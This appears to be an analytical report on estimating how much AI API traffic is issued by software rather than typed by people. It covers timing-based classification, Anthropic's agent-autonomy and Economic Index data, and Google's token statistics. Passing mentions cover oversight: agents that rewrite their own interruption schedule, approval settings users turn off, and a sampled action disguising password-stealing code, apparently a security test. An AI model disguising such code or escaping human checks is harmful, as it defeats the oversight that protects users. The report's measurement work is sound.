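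An installed timer doesn't prove that calls went out without a person's help. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that heartbeats and other scheduled tasks were buggy and often failed to start in its experiments with OpenClaw agents. Most actions that looked autonomous still involved a person, for example to restart a job or tell the agent to check its email. The production records from the OpenClaw-like assistant don't show how common this is, because they cover only sessions in which the agent fetched a web page. Chang and colleagues also don't separate runs started by a timer from those started by a typed message.

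In some systems, the model can also change the schedule. *CORAL* (2026) describes a research system in which several agents try to improve solutions to open-ended problems. By default, a managing program interrupts an agent after each evaluated attempt and prompts it to reflect on the result. After every tenth attempt, the program also prompts it to combine what the agents have learned. An agent can change these settings while it runs. For instance, it can choose to reflect only after every third attempt, or add a new kind of interruption with a prompt it wrote. A person started the system and allowed such changes, but a model then determined when some later calls would happen and what prompts they would contain.

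## Telling software-issued calls from typed ones in traffic records

Researchers rarely see the text of AI calls, because providers withhold it to protect their customers' privacy. For the most part, only providers can classify calls by content, and outsiders work from logs with one line per call. The log released with *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) lists each call's account, model, endpoint (the address that received the call), start and finish times, and number of tokens in and out. It has no field for whether a person typed the call, so analysts have to infer this from patterns such as timing.

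A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Count every call to a batch endpoint as software-issued and set it aside.
2. Group the remaining calls by account and model, and measure the gap between the end of each call and the start of the next.
3. Look for calls that recur at regular intervals.
4. Plot each account's calls by hour and by day of the week, in the account's own time zone if possible.
5. Check for streaming and for prompts that begin alike.
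6. Classify the busiest accounts one by one and a random sample of the rest, with a third category for accounts that the evidence doesn't settle.

The signals in steps 1 to 5 run roughly from strongest to weakest, and every one of them can mislead.

### Batch endpoints

A call sent through a batch endpoint is almost by definition issued by software, since the provider's queue determines when it runs. The absence of batch calls is much weaker evidence that people typed the requests, because a firm whose software uses a cheap model may not bother with the batch discount.

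Batch calls can also distort the other signals if the analyst leaves them in, since a job submitted in the afternoon may appear in the log as a burst at 3 a.m.

### Gaps too short for typing

At 40 words a minute, a ten-word message takes 15 seconds to type, and most people read the previous answer first. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, users usually took more than a minute to reply, while most tools finished in under a second. A call that starts less than a second after the previous one ended therefore probably came from software. Gaps of 1 to 15 seconds are ambiguous, because people also click suggested replies or type "yes". A gap of several minutes is also ambiguous, because software that runs hourly leaves long gaps too.

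Measuring the gap from the end of one call to the start of the next matters because a start-to-start gap includes the time the model spent answering. In those coding sessions, the median answer took 5.7 seconds, and one in ten took more than 22 seconds. With start-to-start gaps, an agent's next step after a slow answer can look like a typed message.

Two logs from Alibaba's cloud service allow a partial check, because one covers calls from the company's own chat products and the other covers calls through its API. Servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins the same way. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 percent of these reuses came within ten minutes in the chat log and within ten seconds in the API log. Most reuse was within a single account, so the difference largely reflects how quickly accounts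 sent similar calls. But the logs record which interface each call used, not whether a person triggered it, so messages typed into another company's chatbot would also be in the API log.

Some short gaps between calls come from a person's ordinary typing. A code editor may request a suggestion whenever the programmer pauses, so ten seconds of typing might lead to five calls with a person behind each one.

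### Regular intervals

Scheduled calls are recognisable because people usually set timers for round times, such as the start of an hour. If calls arrived at random, one in 720 would fall in the first five seconds of an hour. An account with a fifth of its calls in those five seconds almost certainly uses a scheduler.

Another measure is the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between calls divided by their mean. It is close to zero for a job that sends a call every hour, about 1 for calls that arrive independently, and above 1 for calls that come in bursts.

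A scheduled job that sends 200 calls at 3 a.m. every day will have a high coefficient of variation in the time between calls, even though its schedule is regular. The analyst should therefore group calls that are close together into bursts and measure the time between bursts. Random delays, which programmers sometimes add so that thousands of jobs don't start in the same second, also hide the regularity.

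Daily patterns are harder to interpret than hourly ones. In month-long plots of individual accounts, Nixon and colleagues found several accounts that sent calls at regular intervals, and they suggest recurring daily activity or scheduled jobs as explanations. Someone who asks for a news summary every morning can look much like a timer set for 8 a.m., but a person is much less likely to send a call every hour through the night.

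### Nights and weekends

People sleep, and most work less at weekends, so the calls they type should follow daily and weekly cycles. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared chat and API calls at a regional provider of OpenAI's models with more than 3,000 users. Chat traffic rose during working hours and on weekdays. API traffic, which made up about 95 percent of the calls in the paper's breakdown, came in irregular bursts that the researchers thought might be automated.

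*Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a week of Microsoft's traffic from November 2024. Requests that needed a quick answer followed a daily cycle. Requests that could wait for hours, such as nightly document summaries, arrived at a lower rate that stayed stable all week.

A steady rate like this allows a rough estimate of software's share of a whole log. Suppose a service averages 100,000 calls an hour and its quietest hour has 65,000. If software runs at a constant rate and people send almost nothing in the quietest hour, the remaining 35 percent of calls follow the human day. But on a worldwide service some people are always awake, so the quietest hour includes typed messages and 35 percent is too low an estimate of the typed share.

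Software that runs during office hours biases the estimate the other way, and this may be the larger error. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied calls through AI Ping, a service that routes requests to many providers. Calls were lowest from 6 to 8 a.m. Beijing time and peaked from 3 to 4 p.m. The number of active users rose again between 9 and 11 p.m., but calls did not rise to match, so there were fewer calls per user than in the afternoon. Li and colleagues suspect that batch jobs and automated workflows contribute much of the weekday peak.

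Coding agents add to this problem because they run during their developers' working hours. People issue about 11 percent of coding agents' calls, so if the entire 35 percent came from these agents, people would issue only about 4 percent of the total. A daily rhythm is good evidence that people influence the traffic, but it doesn't show that they issue the calls.

### Streaming

A provider can *stream* a response, sending the words as the model generates them so that a reader can start before the end. Streaming does little for a program that needs a finished label or a complete table, so developers often leave it off, and a non-streamed response therefore suggests that software issued the call.

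Streaming is a weak sign that a person typed the call, because programmers turn it on or off for many reasons. A coding agent may stream its output so the user can watch, although software issues most of its calls. A children's homework app might not stream its answers to typed questions, because it has to screen each whole answer before showing it.

Many providers offer a "chat" endpoint, which accepts a list of conversation turns, and an older "completion" endpoint, which continues a single piece of text. Programs use both, so a call to the chat endpoint is not evidence that a person was chatting.

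### Repeated prompt templates

A program usually puts the same instructions, such as "Sort this review into one of four categories", before each new item. *WAKMan* (2026) describes single-turn calls from services as a fixed template followed by material that never recurs. In a conversation, each call repeats the earlier turns, so the beginning it shares with the previous call keeps growing.

An analyst can detect a repeated template without seeing the text. The Alibaba logs replace every four tokens with a scrambled code, and identical tokens get the same code, so identical openings remain visible. Other logs give the number of tokens that the server reused from earlier calls. If an account's calls reuse exactly 812 tokens each time while their total length varies, they probably share an 812-token template.

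Templates are the weakest of the six signals because chat products use them too. The company that runs a chat app usually puts a long block of instructions before the user's typed message. In one coding-agent session that Chang and colleagues examined, standing instructions of this kind made up 99.7 percent of the first call.

Some automated calls also share little input with one another. Chang and colleagues found that a coding agent could reuse up to 99 percent of its input, while a research agent that rearranged its material for each call reused 1 percent or less. Reuse may also be low only because the server had deleted its saved work or the call went to a different machine.

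### A year of calls on one platform

In August 2026, Nixon and colleagues released a log of 6.12 billion calls made from 314,970 accounts to 9,174 models between April 2025 and April 2026. They call the platform "CompanyX", but two of the five authors give Chutes as their affiliation, and the name of the data repository includes "chutes".

About half of consecutive calls by the same account to the same model arrived within 0.1 seconds of each other, about 80 percent within 10 seconds, and 99 percent within 15 minutes. Few models can finish an answer in 0.1 seconds, so in roughly half of cases the later call probably didn't depend on the earlier answer. That rules out a single person in conversation and also a simple agent loop, which waits for each output before it continues. More likely sources are a program that sends many requests in parallel, an agent with several subagents, or an account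 that many people share.

The typical account was much slower, with a median gap of minutes between calls for most of the year. Both figures can be right because a few very busy accounts make most of the calls. If 99 people each send 50 calls a day and one program sends 100,000, people hold 99 percent of the accounts but send less than 5 percent of the calls.

Several trends during the year suggest more calls were coming from software. The typical gap between an account's calls shortened towards early 2026, which Nixon and colleagues tentatively link to agents. Non-streamed calls made up a growing share of traffic. The median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while the median input stayed in the thousands. We would expect long inputs and short outputs from labeling jobs and from agents, which often output just a tool call.

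The fall in output length is weaker evidence than it looks. Every call was counted equally, so a few heavy accounts could have caused most of the fall. When Nixon and colleagues calculated a median for each account and compared accounts by the date they joined, the change in output length was smaller.

The same log also contains good evidence of people. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings in Universal Time, which covers the end of the European working day and much of the American one. It fell overnight and at weekends throughout the year. Timers alone are unlikely to have produced this pattern. The gaps also fit how each model is used. They were shortest for MiniMax-M2.5, which customers use heavily for coding and agents, and longest for DeepSeek-R1, whose long answers take people time to read.

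### One account, many people

In most logs, a "user" is an account and may not be a person. A company that runs a tutoring app might send all its customers' questions to a model provider through one account. Nixon and colleagues suggest that some of the busiest users in their data are applications, proxy services that pass on other people's requests, or programs that choose among models.

About 700 people chatting at once through one account can produce calls so close together that half the gaps are under 0.1 seconds, even when every call is typed by hand. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who chat with a reasoning model typically send a message about every 100 seconds, so 700 of them would send about 7 messages per second. If messages arrive independently at a rate of *r* per second, the share of gaps shorter than *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*rt*), which is about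 half when *r* is 7 and *t* is 0.1.

Shared accounts of this kind can't explain the whole Chutes log. At 6.9 calls per second, almost no gap would exceed 10 seconds, but about a fifth of the gaps in the log did. However, short gaps alone aren't enough to establish what share of the rest had no person behind them.

Burstiness is weak evidence that software issued the calls. Hundreds of people acting independently send messages at a fairly smooth rate, with a coefficient of variation near 1 for the gaps between messages, while a program often submits many calls at once. In Xiang and colleagues' data, calls to a role-playing model, which people mostly reach through chatbots, were not bursty at any time of day, while calls to the large general-purpose model were bursty for days at a time. But a fraud check that runs at every card payment would also produce smooth traffic, because shoppers act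 independently.

A better test is to separate the account's calls into conversations and measure the gaps between calls in each one. Gaps of a minute or two would suggest people. Nixon and colleagues reconstructed conversations for another purpose, using only token counts. For each call, they searched the account's ten most recent unmatched calls to the same model and endpoint for the one whose combined input and output came closest to the new call's input without exceeding it. If one call had 1,200 tokens of input and 300 of output, a later call with 1,540 tokens of input could be its continuation, with 40 tokens of new text.

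On a busy shared account, the last ten calls are far too few to search. At 6.9 calls per second, a reply that comes after 100 seconds is about 690 calls later. Searching the last thousand calls would find the earlier call, but also many unrelated calls that happen to fit. The test is therefore least reliable on busy shared accounts, where it is most needed, unless the log includes scrambled text like Alibaba's.

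Software-issued calls can also look typed when one program uses many accounts. Nixon and colleagues saw many accounts start calling the same model at about the same time, and suggest that customers may be spreading traffic across accounts to stay under the platform's limits. A program that sends one call a second, rotating through 100 accounts, leaves 100 seconds between calls on each account, which is the pace of a person chatting. Comparing when different accounts started calling the model can reveal this.

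### A few heavy clients

Xiang and colleagues studied 3.54 billion calls to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud over four months. They define a client as either an end user or an application that relies on the service, so the client label does not separate people from software. Over two days, 29 of the 2,412 clients of one small general-purpose model sent 90 percent of its calls.

Because the calls are so concentrated, an analyst could account for nine in ten of them by finding out what those 29 clients do, either from Alibaba's sales staff or from the clients' websites. A random sample of 100 clients would probably include only one of the 29.

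Misclassifying any one client can noticeably distort the estimate, because the 29 clients average 3 percent of the calls each and the largest presumably send far more. Mistaking a chatbot company for a data-labeling firm could make the estimated share of software-issued calls wrong by 10 or 20 percentage points.

Heavy clients also determine when the traffic changes. Xiang and colleagues traced a Tuesday-night burst to a peak in one client's calls. Over the two days, the largest clients' call rates rose and fell, but the length and burstiness of their calls mostly stayed the same. An analyst can therefore probably keep a client's classification for a while, but needs to update the client's share of traffic regularly.

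Other models have less concentrated traffic. For DeepSeek-R1, the top 10 of 25,913 clients sent only half of the calls. The rest came from thousands of smaller clients, so the analyst also needs a random sample, weighted by the number of calls.

### Three accounts, ten calls each

Suppose an analyst has ten consecutive start times from each of three invented accounts:

| Call | Account A | Account B | Account C |
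|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:11 | 22:00:02 | 20:14:07.02 |
| 2 | 09:03:48 | 23:00:01 | 20:14:07.09 |
| 3 | 09:06:20 | 00:00:02 | 20:14:07.13 |
| 4 | 09:07:35 | 01:00:03 | 20:14:07.31 |
| 5 | 09:15:02 | 02:00:02 | 20:14:07.34 |
| 6 | 11:40:17 | 03:00:01 | 20:14:07.52 |
| 7 | 11:42:05 | 04:00:02 | 20:14:07.58 |
| 8 | 14:21:33 | 05:00:02 | 20:14:07.60 |
| 9 | 14:23:10 | 06:00:03 | 20:14:07.83 |
| 10 | 14:29:54 | 07:00:02 | 20:14:07.91 |

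She then goes through the signals in order:

| Signal | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch endpoint | No | No | No |
| Gaps between starts | 75 seconds to 2 hours 39 minutes | 1 hour, give or take a second | 0.02 to 0.23 seconds |
| Regular intervals | No | Yes | No |
| Calls at night | None | Every hour | Not covered by these ten |
| Streaming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared opening | 900 tokens | 350 tokens | 1,100 tokens |
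| First classification | Person | Software | Software |

Account A probably belongs to someone using a chat app, and the shared opening is the app's own instructions. The test for short gaps would not flag account B, since an hour is plenty of time to type, but nobody sends a message on the hour all night. The analyst classifies account C as software because no one can type ten messages in a second.

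Account C is misclassified. It belongs to a language-learning app whose server forwards each learner's message to the model as it arrives. If 1,000 learners each sent a message every 100 seconds, they would produce ten calls a second. The analyst relied on the short gaps between calls because they rank above streaming, but that ranking assumes one person per account. She should have taken the streaming as a reason to check a full week of calls, which would have shown traffic falling by four-fifths at night. Even then, she should have classed the account as unsettled until she learned who ran it, because an agent service with many daytime users could leave the same pattern.

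She classified two of the three accounts correctly, but her estimate is far off because the one she got wrong, C, sends nearly all the calls. If C averages five calls a second over the whole day, it sends 432,000 calls, while A sends 10 and B sends 24. She estimates that people issued 0.002 percent of the day's calls, but the true figure is 99.99 percent.

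## How often a person appears in one provider's API traffic

A provider can analyse the text of its calls as well as their timing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, taken from the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so they had Claude read each tool call along with the instructions and conversation that led to it. If Claude read the tool calls one at a time, the study itself required about a million software-issued calls.

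Claude classified 73 percent of the tool calls as having a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87 percent on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If those classifications are correct, 27 percent of the tool calls had nobody involved, and the rate was about two and a half times as high on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

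Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. The second explanation relies on data from Claude Code, because Anthropic couldn't measure how long each API user had worked with Claude.

### A person in the loop may not have issued the call

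Users can be in the loop without issuing the calls themselves, so the 73 percent figure is closer to the session reading of "a human initiates every call" than to the strict reading.

The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues logged made an average of 8.8 model calls per typed task. If the API's agents work the same way, and the last call of each task produces a written answer while every other call names one tool, the average task has 7.8 tool calls. At most one of these, or 13 percent, comes from the call that the person issued. Taking 13 percent of the 73 percent gives a rough estimate that people issued the calls behind at most about 9 percent of the tool calls in the sample.

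Even the session-level interpretation is hard to test with these data. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions, so the researchers studied single tool calls. Claude could see the earlier conversation included with each call, but usually couldn't tell how long ago a person had last typed.

### Why the true share is probably lower than 73 percent

When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes identified a human when there wasn't one. Many transcripts contain text written by a person who isn't directing the work. For example, a program that screens forum posts for abuse sends the model a message from a human who probably doesn't know about the call. A saved instruction can cause the same confusion because a program can put it where a typed message would go.

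Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds on human involvement. How far the true share lies below 73 percent depends on how often Claude saw a person in a tool call that had none. If Claude made this mistake in a fraction *f* of the tool calls without a person, and never missed a real one, the true share with a person, *h*, satisfies 0.73 = *h* + *f*(1 − *h*), so *h* = (0.73 − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

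| Unattended tool calls that Claude mislabels | True share with a person | True share with nobody |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27% |
| 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 64% | 36% |
| 50% | 46% | 54% |

Anthropic's notes give no rate for this error. They use "sometimes" in one place and "often" in another, so any of the last three rows could be right. A larger sample would not help, because the main uncertainty is in the labels. With almost a million independent tool calls, random sampling error would be under a tenth of a percentage point.

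One of the notes also gives 80 percent, rather than 73, as the upper bound on tool calls with direct human oversight. In the main text, 80 percent is the share of tool calls from agents with at least one safeguard, which can be either a human approval step or a restriction on what the agent may do. A restriction, such as a rule against deleting files, works without anyone present, so 73 percent is the better bound for estimating human presence. By that bound, at least about 27 percent of tool calls had no one present. The most cautious estimate would use the note's 80 percent, which lowers the minimum to 20 percent.

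Both minimums assume that a person leaves some trace in the text. Suppose an employee clicks "update forecast" and the app sends the same fixed prompt that a timer would send. Neither Claude nor a researcher checking its label against the same transcript could detect the click. Anthropic's researchers couldn't learn from their hand checks how common such cases are unless they also knew how the software worked.

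### What the sample leaves out

The sample contains only tool calls, so it excludes every model call that ends in plain text or a label. Leaving out automated jobs like the nightly ticket sorting described earlier makes human involvement look more common than it is, while leaving out chatbots that answer typed questions without using tools makes it look less common.

These omissions could change the result greatly. Suppose 60 of every 100 API calls produce one tool call each, and 27 percent of those, or about 16, have no person involved. If the other 40 calls come mostly from labeling jobs and 80 percent of them are unattended, they add 32, for a total of 48 percent. If they come mostly from chatbots and 10 percent are unattended, they add four, for a total of 20 percent. The 60-40 split is invented, but applying the 27 percent to all API traffic requires some assumption about the calls without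 tools.

Anthropic also warns that the sample overrepresents deployments with many tool calls in a row, such as long coding sessions. An agent that edits files 100 times has 100 chances to enter the sample, while one that books a table in a single step has one. The sample therefore gives a distorted picture of the typical agent, but its weighting is right for measuring a share of traffic.

The 73 percent average is a poor guide to fields other than software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. No other field accounts for more than a few percent. If people were involved in 85 percent of the coding calls, for example, they would be involved in only about 61 percent of the rest. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for coding and other fields, so a firm that uses agents for customer service can't assume that the average applies to it.

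Anthropic can't observe some human review. An agent might draft a contract with no sign of a person in the transcript, and a lawyer might then read it in another program. That review comes after the call, so it doesn't change who initiated the call. The researchers also couldn't separate real work from tests. They suspect that many of the riskiest actions, such as disguising a way to steal passwords as ordinary code, were security evaluations.

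### Work that runs by itself

Claude also scored each tool call for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, where low means the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions and high means it works independently. Automated system health checks during heartbeats, the timed wake-ups described earlier, averaged 8.0. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7, sending meeting reminders 7.6, and monitoring email for urgent business messages 7.5. Most of these actions carry little risk, and the health checks scored 1.1 on a similar scale for possible harm. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through.

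Timers or incoming messages could start all of these tasks, but the autonomy score doesn't measure whether anyone is present. A nightly ticket-sorting job would probably score low because it follows exact instructions, even if everyone is asleep when it runs. A task may also score high while a programmer watches all of it, for example after telling an agent to "make the site faster."

### What "automated" means in the Economic Index

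Anthropic also publishes figures on API traffic in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and companies use Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified 77 percent of business use through the API as "automated", compared with about 50 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. The 77 percent figure does not measure the share of API calls that had no person behind them.

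In the Index, a use is automated if the user hands over a task with little further input. Automated use is either *directive*, where Claude completes the task with minimal discussion, or a *feedback loop*, where the user also gives feedback as needed. Other uses are *augmentation*, in which the user learns about a topic, works through a task with Claude step by step, or asks for feedback on their own work.

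In its June 2026 report, Anthropic gives "translate this document" as an example of a directive request. A person who types this into a chat window has issued the call directly, but Anthropic still counts the conversation as automated. In its example of a feedback loop, the user types two requests, first to edit an email and then to make it more casual.

Each use below has the label it would probably receive. The call counts exclude any extra calls an app makes on its own.

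| Use | Label in the Index | Calls issued by a person |
|---|---|---|
| A typed request to translate a document | Automated | 1 of 1 |
| An email edited over four typed messages | Automated | 4 of 4 |
| A blog post written together over 13 typed messages | Augmented | 13 of 13 |
| A coding task with one typed prompt and nine calls | Automated | 1 of 9 |
| Nightly sorting of 20,000 support tickets | Automated | 0 of 20,000 |
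| A nightly program that sends staff reports for critique | Augmented | 0 of all calls |

The last row is the least obvious. A call containing an employee's report and the question "What are the weaknesses of this draft?" looks like a request for feedback, whether a person or software sent it.

Customer service, which is common in API traffic, causes similar confusion. If a customer types each billing question into a company's chatbot, a person is behind each call, even though that person isn't an employee and the company sees the work as automated.

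API traffic is also hard to compare with Claude.ai traffic because the Index counts whole conversations on Claude.ai but individual records in the API. A chat with 13 typed messages counts once, while a coding agent's session can count many times because the software splits it into smaller calls that the Index labels as separate tasks.

The choice of classifier also affects the result. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to label the August 2025 conversations on Claude.ai and found 49 percent automated. When they repeated the work with the older Sonnet 3.7, the figure was 45 percent. The four-point difference is small compared with the gap between the API and the chat site, but as large as some of the changes between reports.

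### The fall in February 2026

Anthropic's next report (2026) found that automated use still dominated API traffic in November 2025, but had fallen to 45 percent on Claude.ai. Office and administrative tasks, such as managing email and processing documents, had grown by three percentage points to 13 percent of API use. Anthropic took this as a sign that businesses were automating more of their routine work. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* notes that the split between automated and augmented use only loosely matches the use of agents, which the data don't track separately.

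In its March 2026 report, which covers a week in early February, Anthropic writes that automation "decreased sharply" in API traffic. The main text gives no percentage, and the chart is in an appendix. Anthropic also describes coding work as moving from the chat site to "more automated workflows" in the API, which seems to contradict the decrease.

Claude Code probably explains much of it. By February, Claude Code made up a large share of the API sample, and a coding session often contains several rounds of requests and corrections. A classifier given one call from the middle of such a session may label it augmented because the text shows a person and a model working together, even though the call was most likely sent because a tool had finished running.

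The automated share can therefore fall while the share of software-issued calls rises. For example, if Claude labels 770 of 1,000 API calls automated and software issued 700 of the 1,000, the shares are 77 and 70 percent. If a coding agent then adds 1,000 calls, of which Claude labels 400 automated and software issued 890, the automated share falls to about 59 percent and the software-issued share rises to about 80 percent. The 890 matches the coding logs described earlier, while the 700 and the 400 are assumptions. With other assumptions the two shares would move together, so the Index figure can't be used to estimate the share of calls without a person, or even its rough trend.

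In the same report, Anthropic highlights two kinds of API work whose shares had at least doubled since November. One is sales outreach, which includes researching possible customers, filling gaps in customer records and drafting cold emails. The other is trading and market monitoring, in which Claude watches prices or positions, proposes investments and tells traders about market conditions.

These tasks are better examples of work without a person than the automated share is, although a person may still start some of them. A salesperson might request each email draft, but a program that monitors a market all day is unlikely to need someone to request each check. These tasks may also be a small part of the traffic. Anthropic looked for growth among tasks that appeared at least 300 times, and 300 records would be only 0.03 percent of a sample of one million.

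### One prompt or thirteen

For the June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling, which makes hourly patterns visible. Personal use makes up a larger share of API traffic at weekends, as it does in chat, so at least some API traffic follows people's working week.

The report also compares how people produce blog posts and articles with different products. The requests were similar, but the median conversation in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

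A writer who moves from chat to Claude Code might go from issuing 13 calls per post to issuing one. The total number of calls per post could rise or fall, depending on how many steps the agent takes, but software would issue all but one of them.

How much people leave to Claude's judgment seems to depend more on the product than on the model. Anthropic rated this on a scale from 1 to 5 for each conversation, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. Among conversations with Sonnet models alone, the difference was still 0.26 points. An estimate of person-issued calls therefore needs usage data by product rather than by model.

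Anthropic's index page lists June 26, 2026 as its last update. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model sort interactive sessions by type of work and compared the results with automatic records of each session. More than 90 percent of the sessions that the model labeled as creating or changing code had code changes on record. A similar check for human presence would compare Claude's labels with records of when somebody typed, at least in Anthropic's own products.

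### What people do after the first prompt

A person who types one prompt may still supervise the work. In the autonomy study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code ran in interactive sessions before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes over about three months, as of early January 2026.

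By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary. But they may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction no matter how closely they watched.

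The agent often asks the user for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of such stops). The user's reply is a call issued by a person, but the model's question determined when the reply was needed and much of what it was about. Counting typed messages can therefore overstate how much of the initiative came from the user.

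How closely a person can follow the work also depends on how many agents they run. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. An employee who divided an hour equally among six agents would have ten minutes for each. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic does, but its example shows that a session can count as interactive even when a person has little time to follow it.

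Anthropic uses the Claude Code findings to argue against laws that would require a human to approve every action. It expects such rules to slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and recommends asking whether people can monitor the work and intervene. It wants product developers to give users a reliable view of what agents are doing and simple ways to redirect them. It also wants model developers to train models to recognise when they are unsure and ask.

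The evidence for this advice comes mostly from interactive coding, where a user is usually nearby and can test the result. It supports relaxing approval rules much less for the 27 percent or more of API tool calls that involved no person, since an agent's question is of little use when no one is there to answer. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise.

Its other main recommendation is to monitor agents after release, which includes finding ways to link API calls into sessions without exposing customers' data. If the linked sessions also included the time of each human message, a provider could count the calls made within a minute of the last one, within an hour, or after a weekend without one.

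## Estimating the share of all AI traffic

The companies that run AI models publish little about their traffic, and most of what they publish is in tokens. Estimating software's share of all traffic requires combining those totals with measurements from particular products and making assumptions about traffic that only the companies can see.

### Calls, tokens or computing cost

The same day's traffic can look almost entirely automated or almost entirely human, depending on whether it is measured in requests or spending. Suppose the company that sorts 20,000 support tickets a night also has staff who type 1,000 questions a day. Each ticket goes to GPT-6 Luna and uses 600 input tokens and 20 output tokens. Each question goes to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 100 times as much per token, and uses 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

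| Unit | Typed questions | Ticket sorting | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 20,000 | 95% |
| Tokens | 2.0 million | 12.4 million | 86% |
| Cost at full price | $40.00 | $1.40 | 3% |

Suppose the company's programmers also type 100 coding tasks a day. Each task takes nine calls to GPT-6 Astra, each with 20,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. Software's share of the calls stays at 95 percent, but its share of the cost rises from 3 percent to 74 percent. Discounts for input that the server has already processed would reduce that figure somewhat.

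Calls are the natural unit for judging whether a person or software initiated a request, since each call has one trigger. Cost better indicates how much computing would stop if people stopped typing. But the large providers mostly publish token counts, so an estimate has to start with those.

Token totals can also grow when use does not. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that reasons before it answers, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. If a provider put such a model into its chat app but its API customers kept the old one, the API's share of tokens would fall even if everyone sent the same requests as before.

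### Google's API share

In *I/O 2026* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the company's total at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month and the rate through its model APIs at roughly 19 billion a minute. Over a 30-day month, or 43,200 minutes, the APIs would process 821 trillion tokens, which is 26 percent of the total. In October 2025, Pichai (2025) gave figures of 1.3 quadrillion a month and 7 billion a minute, which works out to 302 trillion a month through the APIs, or 23 percent.

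This division only works if the total includes customers' API use, and it appears to. In *Google I/O 2025* (2025), Pichai described the total as tokens processed "across our products and APIs". The May 2026 speech uses "across our surfaces" instead, but it repeats the earlier totals as part of the same series. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* also lists Google Cloud's API platform among the services in the total, along with the Gemini app and AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with search results. If the total did leave out the API, the May share would be 821 out of 4,021 trillion, or 20 percent.

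The two May figures may cover different weeks, which would affect the estimate because API use was growing fast. In late April, Pichai put the API rate at over 16 billion tokens a minute (*Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026). If the monthly total covers April, the share was closer to 22 percent.

The rate kept rising, to about 22 billion by July, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and to nearly 32 billion by the end of October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

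| Reported | API tokens per minute | API tokens per 30 days | All Google tokens per month | API share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 billion | 302 trillion | 1,300 trillion | 23% |
| April 2026 | 16 billion | 691 trillion | – | – |
| May 2026 | 19 billion | 821 trillion | 3,200 trillion | 26% |
| July 2026 | 22 billion | 950 trillion | – | – |
| October 2026 | 32 billion | 1,382 trillion | – | – |

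Google's API traffic in October 2026 was therefore larger than all of Google's AI traffic a year earlier. The API's share of Google's AI traffic can't be updated without a new figure for the total. For the share to still be 26 percent, the total would have to be about 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month.

### Why the API share is not the software-issued share

The API share only approximates the software-issued share. People send some API calls, which makes the estimate too high, and programs send some of the other traffic, which makes it too low.

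| Traffic | Counted under | Effect of using the API share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions typed into another company's chatbot | API | Overstates software's share |
| Prompts a developer tests by hand | API | Overstates it slightly |
| Extra calls behind one typed message | Google's products | Understates it |
| Scheduled digests and background agents | Google's products | Understates it |
| Coding agents used by Google's own engineers | Probably Google's products | Understates it |

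The May announcements included several products of the fourth kind. Daily Brief prepares a morning digest of the user's inbox, calendar and tasks, and "information agents" in Search run in the background all day, looking for news on topics the user has chosen. The API rate would not include any of these products' calls.

Pichai said that Google's internal developer tools went from half a trillion tokens a day in March to more than three trillion in May. Three trillion a day is about 90 trillion a month, or 3 percent of Google's total if the total includes internal use. Most of those tokens presumably come from coding agents, whose requests are largely issued by software.

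AI Overviews are harder to classify. When someone searches for the boiling point of ethanol, a model may write a summary above the links. That call counts as person-issued because a person's query triggered it, although she was asking a search engine and might have preferred only the links. More than 2.5 billion people see Overviews each month, so how these calls are classified could noticeably change the result.

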